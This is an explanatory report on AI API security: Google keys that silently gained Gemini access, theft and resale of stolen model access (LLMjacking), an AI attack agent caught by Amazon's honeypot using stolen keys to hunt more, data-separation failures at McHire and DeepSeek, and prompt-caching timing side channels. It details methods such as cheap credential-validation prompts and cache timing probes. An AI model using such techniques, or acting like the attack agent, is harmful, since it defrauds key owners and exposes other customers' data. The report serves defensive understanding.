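Some owners probably believe that removing the key from the code is enough, while others know that it isn't but are afraid that revoking the key will break something. GitGuardian explains that a company may have the same key in several projects, build systems and container images, and that every program still using it will stop working once the provider revokes it. Giving each program its own key would make revocation less disruptive, because only one program would need a replacement.

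The provider can revoke a key even when the owner ignores every email. Revocation may interrupt a paying customer's service without warning, but this is usually less harmful than leaving a public key active, which lets strangers keep using the account at the customer's expense.

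## Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

Keys leaked in public code are usually secrets published by mistake, but many website owners published Google API keys on purpose, following Google's instructions. Some of those Google keys later gave access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon's study for Truffle Security, reported 2,863 such keys in February 2026.

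### Why Google told developers to publish keys

The shop's chat assistant sends its requests through the shop's server, but a visitor's browser fetches a map on a web page directly from Google. The map's key therefore has to be in the page, where anyone can read it. Google's instructions for its Maps service tell developers to paste the key there. Google's security checklist for Firebase, which provides databases and logins for apps, states that API keys are not secrets.

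This advice made sense because the key was an identifier. An identifier shows which customer a request belongs to, like an account number, but doesn't prove that the sender has permission, as a secret such as a password does. Google Cloud groups a customer's services, keys and bills into projects, and a map key showed Google which project to charge. A Firebase key also only identifies a project, and separate rules control who may read the project's data.

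A public map key still carried some risk, since a stranger could copy it and load maps at the owner's expense. Google offers two kinds of restriction to limit this risk. An application restriction limits where requests may come from, such as the owner's website. An API restriction lists the services the key may call.

Restricting a key to one website is weak protection because Google identifies the website from a request header, and a script can put any name there, as Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) points out. An API restriction doesn't depend on anything the caller writes, because Google stores the list of APIs the key can call.

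### From a map key to a Gemini key

Google used the same kind of key for services whose keys must be kept secret. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* describes a Gemini key as a standard Google API key "behind the scenes". New keys were also unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service enabled in their project.

An unrestricted key can call every service switched on in its project, so it gains access whenever someone adds a service, even if nobody changes the key. A key restricted to a list of services can call only those on the list that are switched on, so it can't call a newly added service unless that service is already on the list.

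Suppose a museum's web designer creates a project in 2022, enables Maps and makes a key. The designer leaves the key unrestricted and pastes it into the museum's "Find us" page. Anyone who copies the key can run up map charges but do little else.

In 2025 an employee wants a program that summarises visitors' letters. The museum already has a project with billing set up, so the employee switches on the Gemini API there. The map key can now call Gemini too. According to Leon, Google displayed no warning, asked for no confirmation and sent no email at this step. The designer may have left the museum by then, and the employee may not know that the map key exists.

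The employee makes a second key for the new program and keeps it on a server. This is good practice, but it doesn't protect the museum, because the published map key gives access to the same service. Without breaking into the museum's computers, a stranger can copy that key from the page and send prompts at the museum's expense. The stranger can also use up the quota, which stops the museum's own program from working.

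The stranger might also reach the letters. Leon writes that anything the owner has stored through the Gemini API is accessible, including uploaded documents and cached text. This may overstate how easily the stranger could copy the letters. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records an August 2026 note that users can download files a model has generated but not files they have uploaded. But a model can read uploaded files, so a stranger with a working key could probably ask it what the letters contain.

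The museum could have avoided this by creating a separate project for the letters program, because switching on Gemini there would not have affected the map key. Restricting the map key to Maps would also have worked.

### What the search found

Leon searched the November 2025 edition of the Common Crawl web archive, which holds about 700 tebibytes of page text, scripts and style sheets. The search found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, global recruiting firms and Google.

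Willison (2026) notes that these keys were tested by requesting Gemini's list of models. This test shows only that Gemini accepted a key, not how many projects contained stored files or how many keys strangers had already used.

Some of the 2,863 keys may never have been map keys, since developers also expose keys that they made for Gemini. Abbi Labs describes this happening when someone adds an AI feature to a website and calls the model directly from the browser. Leon presents all the keys as ones that owners had published for other purposes, but doesn't explain how the search excluded leaked Gemini keys. Fewer than 2,863 keys may therefore have gained access without their owners' knowledge.

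Common Crawl covers only part of the web and does not include mobile apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security company Quokka scanned 250,000 mobile apps and found over 35,000 different Google keys. That figure includes Google keys of any kind, so it is an upper limit on how many of those keys could call Gemini.

The clearest example was one of Google's own keys, which had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon confirmed the date with the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Nothing on the page used AI, yet Gemini accepted the key, which must have gained that access after it was published.

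### Google's response

Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google had some basis for this, since an unrestricted key was supposed to work with every service in its project, and the console warned about unauthorised use when someone created one. On this view, owners who left their keys unrestricted had misconfigured them.

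Leon objected that the order of events made this a flaw in Google's design. The owners had published their keys in the approved way when the keys were harmless identifiers, and Google later gave those keys access that meant they had to be kept secret. The owners could have restricted their keys, but Google had given them little reason to think that a public key would ever give access to private files. The first reply was hard to defend because Google's own engineers had published a key on Google's website in the same way.

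After seeing that example, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini. In January it classified the problem as a "privilege escalation", meaning that a caller could gain powers nobody had intended to grant. It was still working on the underlying cause when the agreed 90 days of secrecy ended on 19 February.

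Google blocked the keys from Gemini but left them working for maps, which was a better choice than revoking them. Revoking them would have broken maps on many websites, and the replacement keys would have been just as public.

### Bills that developers reported

Developers reported large bills in the months after the study, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites three examples. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, a Canadian small business owner reported a $10,000 bill, and a third person said an attacker had run up $1 million.

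These are the customers' own accounts, given on Reddit, by email and in a chat group. Truffle Security does not report whether Google refunded any of the charges. It describes the key in the $82,000 case as a stolen Gemini key, without saying whether it was originally created for another service. The three bills show how much a stranger with a working Gemini key can cost its owner, but they are weaker evidence of how often map keys were the cause.

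The $82,000 bill works out to about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, an owner who checks the account once a day could lose about $41,000 between checks. Google recommends billing alerts in its advice on Gemini keys, and in March 2026 it added spend caps for individual projects.

### Which keys work in late 2026

Google closed the main route in stages. On 7 May 2026 the Gemini API began blocking unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time. From 19 June it rejected all unrestricted keys, a change Google said was meant to reduce unauthorised use and billing risks. The Google Cloud console also began requiring users to choose at least one service for each new key.

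Google also introduced a new type of key, the authorisation key or "auth key". Since 28 May, all new keys from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, have been auth keys. A standard key shows only which project to charge, but an auth key is tied to a service account, an identity that a customer creates for a program. Administrators can give that identity its own permissions. Auth keys work only with Gemini by default, and Google says it can quickly block any leaked ones it detects.

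| Type of key | Can it call Gemini? |
|---|---|
| Standard key with no restrictions | No, since 19 June 2026 at the latest |
| Standard key restricted to other services, such as Maps | No |
| Standard key whose list includes Gemini | Apparently yes |
| Auth key | Yes, and by default it can call nothing else |

The third row is uncertain because Google changed its plans. Google had announced in its documentation that Gemini would reject every standard key in September 2026, and Truffle Security assumed this in its follow-up. But Tech Dev Notes reported on 26 September, without giving a reason, that Google had removed the announcement. Google's release notes up to 13 October contain no new date. Abbi Labs updated its summary of Google's documentation on 29 November and still listed only unrestricted keys as rejected.

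Compatibility problems may have contributed to the change. In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini rejected the new keys in requests sent through Google's own Python software. Rejecting every standard key would also have stopped programs whose owners had restricted their keys properly.

The museum's map key can no longer call Gemini, but Google made this change only at the Gemini API. According to Abbi Labs, an old unrestricted key still works with every other service in its project, including any enabled later. If Google adds another service that requires a secret credential, that service will need its own rule to block these keys.

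An owner can also manually give a public key access to Gemini. The first remedy in the June announcement was to restrict an existing key to Gemini. Doing this to a key on a public page would break the page's map and leave a working Gemini key in public. In its fuller instructions, Google avoids this by telling owners of a shared key to leave Gemini off its list of allowed APIs and make a separate key for Gemini. Abbi Labs warns that AI coding agents can make a similar mistake by adding Gemini to the list for a Firebase key already in an app and reusing that key.

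### Making each key name its services

The underlying fault was an authorisation rule that treated an empty list of allowed services as permission for everything. LiteLLM's MCP login had much the same fault. Under the safer rule, a key can call only the services its owner has named, so a key with an empty list can call none.

This takes more work, because when a developer adds a service, existing keys won't work with it until someone makes a new key or edits a list. But that step also makes someone decide whether the key should have that access, which nobody had to do at the museum.

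Even a key restricted to named services can gain new abilities, because those services can add functions. In May 2026 Google added agents to the Gemini API that can run code and browse the web from Google's machines. A key restricted to Gemini in April and intended only for chat could presumably have started those agents a month later. Preventing this requires permissions for particular actions, such as sending a prompt or reading a file.

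Tying a key to a service account allows finer permissions, but the key's access then depends on the account's permissions. An administrator who gives the account a new permission may also expand the access of a key issued a year earlier. Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts leave out requests made with auth keys, so an administrator who relies on those figures could conclude that an account is idle while its key is in use.

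Leon recommends separate keys for public and secret uses. The payment company Stripe has long issued "publishable" keys for web pages and secret keys for servers. This separation helps only if the service also prevents public keys from gaining access that should require a secret key. Giving the two types different formats then makes mistakes easier to spot, because a scanner can flag a secret key on a web page without also flagging the public key for every embedded map. Google's old keys all had the same prefix regardless of what they could access, but its auth keys have a different one.

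Some apps call Gemini directly from a user's phone or browser, where a key would not stay secret. For these apps, Firebase offers App Check, which looks for evidence that a request comes from the genuine app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase planned to require App Check for its Gemini service from 2 November 2026, although owners could postpone the requirement until 21 January 2027. With App Check required, the key can remain a public identifier, because copying it is no longer enough to use the model.

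Owners still have to review their existing keys. Leon advises starting with the oldest, which are the most likely to be on a public page because Google once said it was safe to put them there.

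## Stolen model access and its resale

A thief with a working key can use the models or sell the access. In May 2024 researchers at Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. They suspected the thieves they had watched were selling access but did not see a sale. By November 2026 Google was describing services that sold stolen access by monthly subscription, and victims with bills of up to $1 million.

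### Sysdig's case of May 2024

In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) describes an attack that began on a web server running an unpatched version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The attackers got in through a flaw with a 2021 CVE number, copied credentials for a cloud account, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through that account. The server didn't need any connection to AI, because the cloud credentials on it also gave access to models.

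The attackers had a script that could check credentials without requesting any useful output. It covered ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and the model services in the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, it sent a deliberately faulty request and read the reason for the refusal, which could show that the account had no permission to use the model, or that it had permission and the model was switched on.

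The attackers also checked whether the account recorded prompts. Amazon's standard log shows that someone called a model but doesn't include the text, which the customer has to record separately. OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that appeared to be involved in the attack, does not use Amazon keys from accounts that record prompts. Its developers cite privacy as the reason.

The main evidence that the attackers planned to sell access is a program that forwards requests from many users to AI services through a shared pool of keys, without showing the users the keys. The attackers' script referred to this program, and some requests made with the stolen credentials carried a matching client name. Brucato reasonably inferred a plan to sell access, but a group of friends could have shared stolen keys in the same way. Brucato also found a copy of the program running on the internet, but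 nothing connected that copy to the attack.

The best-known figure from the case, a cost of $46,000 a day, was never on a bill. Brucato calculated it from the prices and limits for Claude 2 on Bedrock. A thousand text tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, an average of $0.016. An account could process 500,000 text tokens a minute in each of Amazon's regions, which are separate groups of data centres. An attacker who used the whole allowance in four regions all day would cost the victim:

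500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Brucato's worst case uses an average price that assumes equal amounts of input and output, so someone who asked short questions and got very long answers could have pushed the cost up towards $69,000. A thief who used the full allowance would also have stopped the owner's programs from using the model.

Attackers became more active later in 2024. Cloud customers had to request access to a model, sometimes by filling in a short form. Brucato had described this requirement as a speed bump, and attackers were soon requesting access themselves, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July. CyberInsider also gives a cost of over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. It describes this both as a potential cost and as what some attacks cost, so it is safer to treat the figure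 as another upper limit. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, a later article with the same main title, adds that attackers began targeting the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and of running a service that let other people make banned images. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

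According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the service consisted of a simple web program and a proxy server. Users typed a description of an image into the program, without having to write code, and the program sent it to the proxy. The proxy added a stolen key and passed the request to Azure, where it looked like a request from the paying customer. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

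The proxy was a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, the program Sysdig had come across. Its use here shows that it suited a resale business, as Brucato had suspected. Anyone could download the program, so the same people may not have carried out the 2024 attack.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The providers often offered several levels of service at different prices.

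In February 2025 Microsoft named four people it accuses of developing the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleges that Yuen's version of the proxy worked with Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so Microsoft's customers were probably not the only victims. Microsoft had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them.

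Microsoft said in its public statement that the keys came from credentials that customers had exposed and the group had collected from public sources. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* gives the same explanation, based on the original complaint. In the amended complaint, however, Microsoft said that it did not know how the defendants obtained all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data. Some keys may therefore have come from public code and others from break-ins.

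The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. After the court papers became public in January 2025, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. One anonymous email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. This is weak evidence of the group's size, but it suggests a service with paying customers.

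These were interim measures, and the claims of computer fraud and racketeering remained allegations. At the end of February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. It reported no arrests or damages in its statement. The seizure disrupted one service. Microsoft considers it a strong deterrent, but it evidently did not deter the wider trade, which Google found thriving less than two years later.

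### The bills that Google reported

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) on 2 November 2026. It draws on break-ins at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes its main figures: charges passed $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the attackers.

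Investigators saw these charges, so they are much stronger evidence than Sysdig's calculations. But they probably aren't typical losses, because companies tend to call in Mandiant after serious incidents. A small business that loses $300 to a stolen key is unlikely to appear in its reports.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one Google case with more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, an average of at least 1,040 a minute. Anthropic allows some customers to send up to 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. A thief could keep up the pace in the Google case without reaching that limit, although separate limits on text tokens might stop someone who sent long prompts.

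A spend cap would have made more difference. Anthropic's customers on standard terms cannot spend more than $200,000 a month, so a thief would need at least five months to run up $1 million on one of their accounts. A thief can run up a bill that large more easily on an account without such a cap, and many of Google's cases began with credentials for cloud accounts.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
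|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Brucato, 2024 | Ceiling calculated from limits and prices |
| Over $100,000 a day | CyberInsider, 2024 | Potential cost with a more expensive model |
| Over 85,000 requests in a day | CyberInsider, 2024 | Observed use |
| Over $100,000 in a day | Muncaster, 2026 | Observed charges in individual incidents |
| Up to $1 million in total | Muncaster, 2026 | Observed charges at some organisations |
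| Over 500,000 calls in under eight hours | Sugue, 2026 | Observed use in one case |

The attackers most often started with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group also tricked people into handing over their logins through a fake application page for joining a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to a model service's real website and asked them to copy data that contained an active access token. The token let the attackers in without a password or a second login step.

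In several incidents, the victim had never used AI models in its cloud account, and the attackers enabled them. Another attacker created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, a tactic Google calls "burn and rotate". Meanwhile, the attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

### How a reseller turns keys into a subscription

Google calls the resale services "LLM Mixers". They work much like LiteLLM or any other gateway, except that the provider keys are stolen. For each request, the reseller's server picks a key that has allowance left. When a victim revokes a key, the server switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

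The reseller needs a pool of keys because any single key has a rate limit and could stop working at any moment. If a service needs *K* working keys and each lasts *L* days on average, it has to find *K*/*L* new ones a day. A service with 200 keys that last 20 days needs ten new keys a day. Using a key heavily earns more from it but also makes its owner more likely to notice a strange bill and revoke the key. A careful reseller would therefore spread its customers over many keys and keep the charges on each one small. The resellers or thieves in Google's report did the opposite and ran up large charges on their victims' keys.

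*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Google's findings, describes a service called Jet Night that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. A reseller that paid for this usage itself would need about 16,700 monthly payments to cover a $1 million bill. Jet Night left the bill to the victim, so it could profit with far fewer customers.

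This also explains how the reseller could afford to offer unlimited use. A company that pays for its models and charges a flat price loses money on its heaviest users, so it has to limit them. A reseller of stolen access doesn't pay for that use, so heavy users only cause some of its keys to stop working sooner.

Antipov's headline puts the half a million calls, the $60 price and the bill together as if they belonged to one incident, but Sugue reports the calls as a separate case. Dividing the bill by the number of calls to get a cost of about $2 per call would therefore be a mistake.

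### Finding, testing and selling access

According to Muncaster, Google has begun to see a division of labour between criminals who obtain access and those who resell it. Criminals test stolen credentials before they are resold, because a credential alone doesn't show which models it can reach or how much its owner can spend.

O RLY CYBER (2026), a social media account that posts security news, summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog on how thieves test Amazon keys. The thieves' tools check that a key works, list the models available in each region, and then send a tiny prompt with the reply limited to four text tokens. At the Claude 2 prices that Sysdig used, a reply of that length costs about a hundredth of a cent, too little to trigger a billing alert. Some tools also estimate the account's value from its credits and search specifically for Claude models.

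A single attacker can also both steal access and use it. Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes* describes an intrusion on 28 November 2025 that began with Amazon credentials in publicly readable storage. The attacker gained full control of the cloud account within eight minutes, used the account's models and tried to rent expensive graphics processors.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a study for the company Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) tried to trace the trade from beginning to end. They put decoy AI servers online and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a scanner that searched for open servers, a validator that tested them, and a marketplace that resold access. The validator tried placeholder keys, listed the models and assessed the quality of their replies. The marketplace offered models from more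 than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took payment in cryptocurrency and through PayPal.

The total of 35,000 sessions is a poor measure of the size of Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar Security's *Active Campaign Detected* attributes the sessions to several groups, and by late January a separate campaign against MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic. Red Sky Alliance, which publishes threat reports, overstates the connection by linking all 35,000 sessions to the operation.

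The link between the validator and the marketplace depends mainly on internet addresses. Cohen and Fogel found that the tests came from infrastructure tied to the marketplace, and they advise operators to block a range of 256 addresses. The marketplace used a hosting company that tolerates criminal customers, so other criminals could have been using nearby addresses. The timing is weaker evidence. Tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, which could mean that the operator ran the scanner or merely read published scan results, in which case the scanner and the marketplace might have been unrelated.

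Cohen and Fogel also found a greeting from someone called "Hecker" on the marketplace's administration page, and technical similarities between the marketplace and another website. These findings help identify who ran the marketplace, but they don't connect it to the decoys. A more direct test would be to buy access, send an unusual question and see whether it arrived at a decoy. The researchers' overview doesn't describe doing this.

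The decoys also differ from what the marketplace sold. An open Ollama server normally runs models that anyone can download, so it can't supply the private models of OpenAI or Anthropic. A marketplace offering access to 30 providers would also need stolen provider keys or gateways that hold them. Someone connected with the marketplace probably tested the decoys, but it is less certain that access to servers like them made up much of what it sold.

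In mid-November 2026 Amazon reported a case that required no marketplace. MadPot, its network of decoys, captured the working notes of an AI agent that carried out attacks. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) explains that the agent ran on stolen API keys and used them to search for more on GitHub and two public software libraries, npm and PyPI. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) adds that such agents also scan for exposed gateways that hold keys. The search costs the attackers almost nothing because the owners of the stolen keys pay for it.

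Amazon had moderate confidence that a Chinese group was involved. In December, its decoys showed that attempts to attack AI systems had risen by about 800%, or ninefold, in six months, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026). This figure counts attempts against decoys, and a few automated tools can make many attempts, so it doesn't mean that nine times as many companies lost money.

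### Who pays

The account owner normally pays for use of a stolen key, because the provider bills the account the key belongs to. Under AWS's division of responsibility, the customer is responsible for dealing with stolen credentials, even if the customer has never used an AI model. If a provider waives part of the bill, the victim's final loss will be smaller than the charges Google reports.

There is a reasonable case for charging customers when someone uses their stolen keys. The customer decides where to keep a key and who may use it, and a provider that always refunded stolen use would invite false claims. But the provider can see activity across accounts, which customers can't. If one server sends requests with keys from 50 unrelated companies, only the provider could notice the pattern. Charging the customer for all of the stolen use gives the provider less reason to look for it.

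Microsoft's case suggests that providers can find resale when they look. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited content. Azure checks prompts and images for such content and monitors for patterns of abuse, but Microsoft does not explain in its complaint which check led to the discovery. A reseller whose customers only wanted programming help would have been harder to spot this way.

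A customer whose key is stolen may lose access to the service as well as face the bill. According to the amended complaint, Microsoft may suspend access for severe or repeated abuse, usually after emailing the customer and allowing time to explain. The customer could therefore receive a warning about images it never requested.

### Why victims notice late

Red Sky Alliance points out that a call to Bedrock with stolen but valid credentials looks the same as a legitimate one. A series of calls, however, can look very different from legitimate use, for example when an account that has only stored files suddenly starts using models in four regions. Google therefore recommends that companies treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident.

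Someone has to watch for this, though, and a company that doesn't use AI models has little reason to check for charges from them. Even a company that does use them may not have turned on prompt logging, in which case it would see that usage had risen but couldn't read the requests to find out why. The attacker in Google's report also deleted service accounts, which makes the search harder.

LLMjacking also runs up costs faster than older kinds of theft such as cryptojacking, where, according to Google, costs usually build up gradually. At $100,000 a day, a theft that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and goes unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday would cost more than $260,000. A spend cap would limit the loss even if nobody was at work.

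### What the buyers want

Many buyers presumably just want to pay less. A discount of 40% to 60% appeals to anyone with a large bill, and unlimited use for $60 a month would suit someone who runs AI agents for hours at a time. Some buyers may not know the access is stolen, because a reseller's website can look much like a legitimate gateway company's.

Others buy stolen access because a provider would not sell them what they want. Storm-2139's customers used its service to make images that Microsoft prohibits. If they had used their own accounts, they would have risked losing them. The proxy shifted that risk to the owners of the stolen keys, and if Microsoft blocked one key, the proxy could switch to another. People whom a provider has already banned can regain access the same way.

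Some buyers may also want to get around national restrictions. Microsoft traced users of Storm-2139 to countries including China and Russia, where OpenAI has not offered its API, but also to the United Kingdom, the United States and India, where it has. Three of the users Microsoft found later, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not appear to have made any prohibited content. They had gained access unlawfully for some other reason, and price is the most obvious one. The evidence doesn't show how many buyers were getting around a national restriction. Identity checks are another barrier. The agent that Amazon caught tried to fake one and failed, which may be part of the reason its operators relied on stolen keys.

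Attackers also buy stolen model access. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" powered by stolen access. A stolen key saves an attacker money and puts the victim's name in the provider's records. Companies that want to copy a model also need a lot of access, though they have often obtained it through fake accounts.

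A lower official price would win back some of the buyers who want a discount, but it wouldn't help those who can't get an official account at all. Both groups depend on keys that keep working after they are stolen. They also depend on the reseller, whose server handles every prompt and reply, so buyers who send private code or business plans through the service are giving them to someone who sells stolen access.

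## Customers who could reach each other's data

A service that fails to keep its customers' data separate can give any customer access to all the others' data, whereas a stolen key gives access to only one customer's. This separation failed in a hiring chatbot because of an ordinary programming mistake, at DeepSeek because of a database with no login, and at several model providers because of a technique that makes replies faster.

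### McHire: reading applications by changing a number

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining McHire, which they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh.

They first tried to manipulate the chatbot but failed because it seemed to give only prepared answers. Then they noticed a small link for Paradox.ai staff on the restaurant owners' login page. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which logged them in as the administrator of a test restaurant.

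This showed them nothing private, because the restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff. To see how the site handled applicants, they applied for one of the restaurant's test jobs and opened their own application. Their browser fetched it from an internal API by its number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name, contact details and answers, along with an access token that would have let them log in as that person.

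This is broken object-level authorisation, the first risk on OWASP's list. Communications of the ACM uses an older name for it, insecure direct object reference. The server accepted the caller as a restaurant administrator, a role that may read applications, but didn't check whether the applicant had applied to that administrator's restaurant.

The weak password was a separate fault, and strengthening it would not have solved the problem. According to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to any restaurant's inbox could have read the same data. A manager at one restaurant could therefore have browsed applications to every other restaurant.

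Because the numbers were consecutive, a program sending 100 requests a second could have tried all 64 million in about a week. A rate limit of one request a second would have stretched that to two years. Long random identifiers would have made guessing hopeless, but they don't replace the missing check, because identifiers end up in links, emails and logs.

### How many applicants were affected

Carroll and Curry report that the data of more than 64 million applicants was exposed. That figure matches the number on their own test application, so it probably counts records created, and one person can have several.

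Paradox.ai disputes what the records were. Its reply, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), says they were chat interactions and that most contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Seven records are too few to settle this, because even if only half of all the records contained personal information, a random sample of seven would include five or more such records 23% of the time.

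As far as anyone has shown, outsiders viewed five people's details, but any account holder could have opened an unknown share of 64 million records by changing a number. Paradox.ai took responsibility, disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed the API soon afterwards. It also promised to start paying researchers who report flaws. The company says its records show that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. This doesn't rule out misuse through other McHire accounts.

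Paradox.ai had paid for regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, but the tests missed both faults. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the company also announced in February 2019 that it had passed two recognised security audits. The weak password was not the only one. Malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device, and these showed that the developer once used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

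### DeepSeek: a database behind the API

DeepSeek's public API requires a key. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found a database behind it that required no credential at all.

Wiz's researchers started by listing about 30 public web addresses belonging to DeepSeek. Most led to harmless pages such as the chat site and the documentation, but on two addresses, less common ports led to ClickHouse, a database program. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* explains that companies use ClickHouse to store and analyse logs, which makes an open copy dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz found the database within minutes of starting to look.

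One table held over a million log entries dating from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who connected had full control of the database, and so could presumably have changed or deleted entries as well as read them.

One conversation can produce many log entries, so the million entries could have come from fewer than a million users. Wiz also warned that, depending on the server's settings, an attacker might have been able to copy passwords and files from it. Wiz did not test this because it avoided intrusive commands. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't say how long the database had been open, whose API keys were in it, or whether anyone else had found it.

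McHire required a login and could identify, to some extent, which restaurant was calling. DeepSeek's database did neither, which is especially harmful when a database holds logs. Engineers log requests to trace faults, often storing every customer's text in the same table. Anyone who can read that table can read all the customers' text, however carefully the public API separates them. A private network and a database password would have kept strangers out, and leaving prompts and keys out of the log would have limited the damage if someone got in anyway.

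### Why a fast reply can reveal another customer's text

Prompt caching can reveal something about other customers even when every login and permission check works. Before a model starts its reply, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each text token, which it uses to process later tokens. In almost all chat models, these numbers depend only on the text up to that point. Two prompts that open with the same 5,000 tokens therefore produce the same numbers for that opening, however they continue. The server can store the numbers and reuse them instead of computing them again.

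This saves a great deal because applications often resend the same text. A chat program sends the whole conversation again with every message, and a coding agent puts the same long instructions in front of every request. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 90% off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains that OpenAI automatically caches any prompt above a minimum length, while Anthropic lets developers mark the parts to cache.

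If all customers share one cache, a fast reply to a text that a caller has never sent before suggests that somebody else sent it recently. Suppose a company has obtained a copy of a rival's confidential offer, 5,000 text tokens long, and wants to know whether the rival's lawyers are working on it with a particular AI service. It sends some requests and times the first text token of each reply. The times here are invented:

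| Request | Time to first text token |
|---|---|
| Three random texts of the same length | 0.82, 0.88 and 0.79 seconds |
| The offer | 0.36 seconds |
| The offer with a different first sentence | 0.84 seconds |
| The offer again | 0.35 seconds |

The offer gets a much faster reply than the random texts, so another customer had probably sent it. Changing its first sentence removes the speedup because a cache match has to start at the beginning of the text. The last request can't show whether another customer sent the offer, since the company's own earlier request had already put it in the cache.

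### Testing 17 providers

Network delays and busy servers also affect reply times, so one fast reply is weak evidence of caching. Gu, Li and colleagues (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025) used a statistical test to check whether faster replies came from caching or chance. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account. From an "attacker" account, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and recorded the time to the first text token. For comparison, they also timed prompts made entirely of new random letters. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

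Without caching, the two sets of times should look alike. Let *F*ₛ(*t*) be the share of prompts with a shared opening that got a reply within *t* seconds, and *F*ₙ(*t*) the same share for new prompts. The test measures the largest gap between them:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ₛ(*t*) − *F*ₙ(*t*)]

If 80% of the shared-opening prompts got a reply within half a second but only 5% of the new ones did, *D* would be at least 0.75. With samples of this size, the probability of a gap of *D* or more arising by chance is roughly e^(−250*D*²). The researchers required a probability below one in 100 million, which means a gap of at least about 27 percentage points, or slightly more after correcting for multiple tests.

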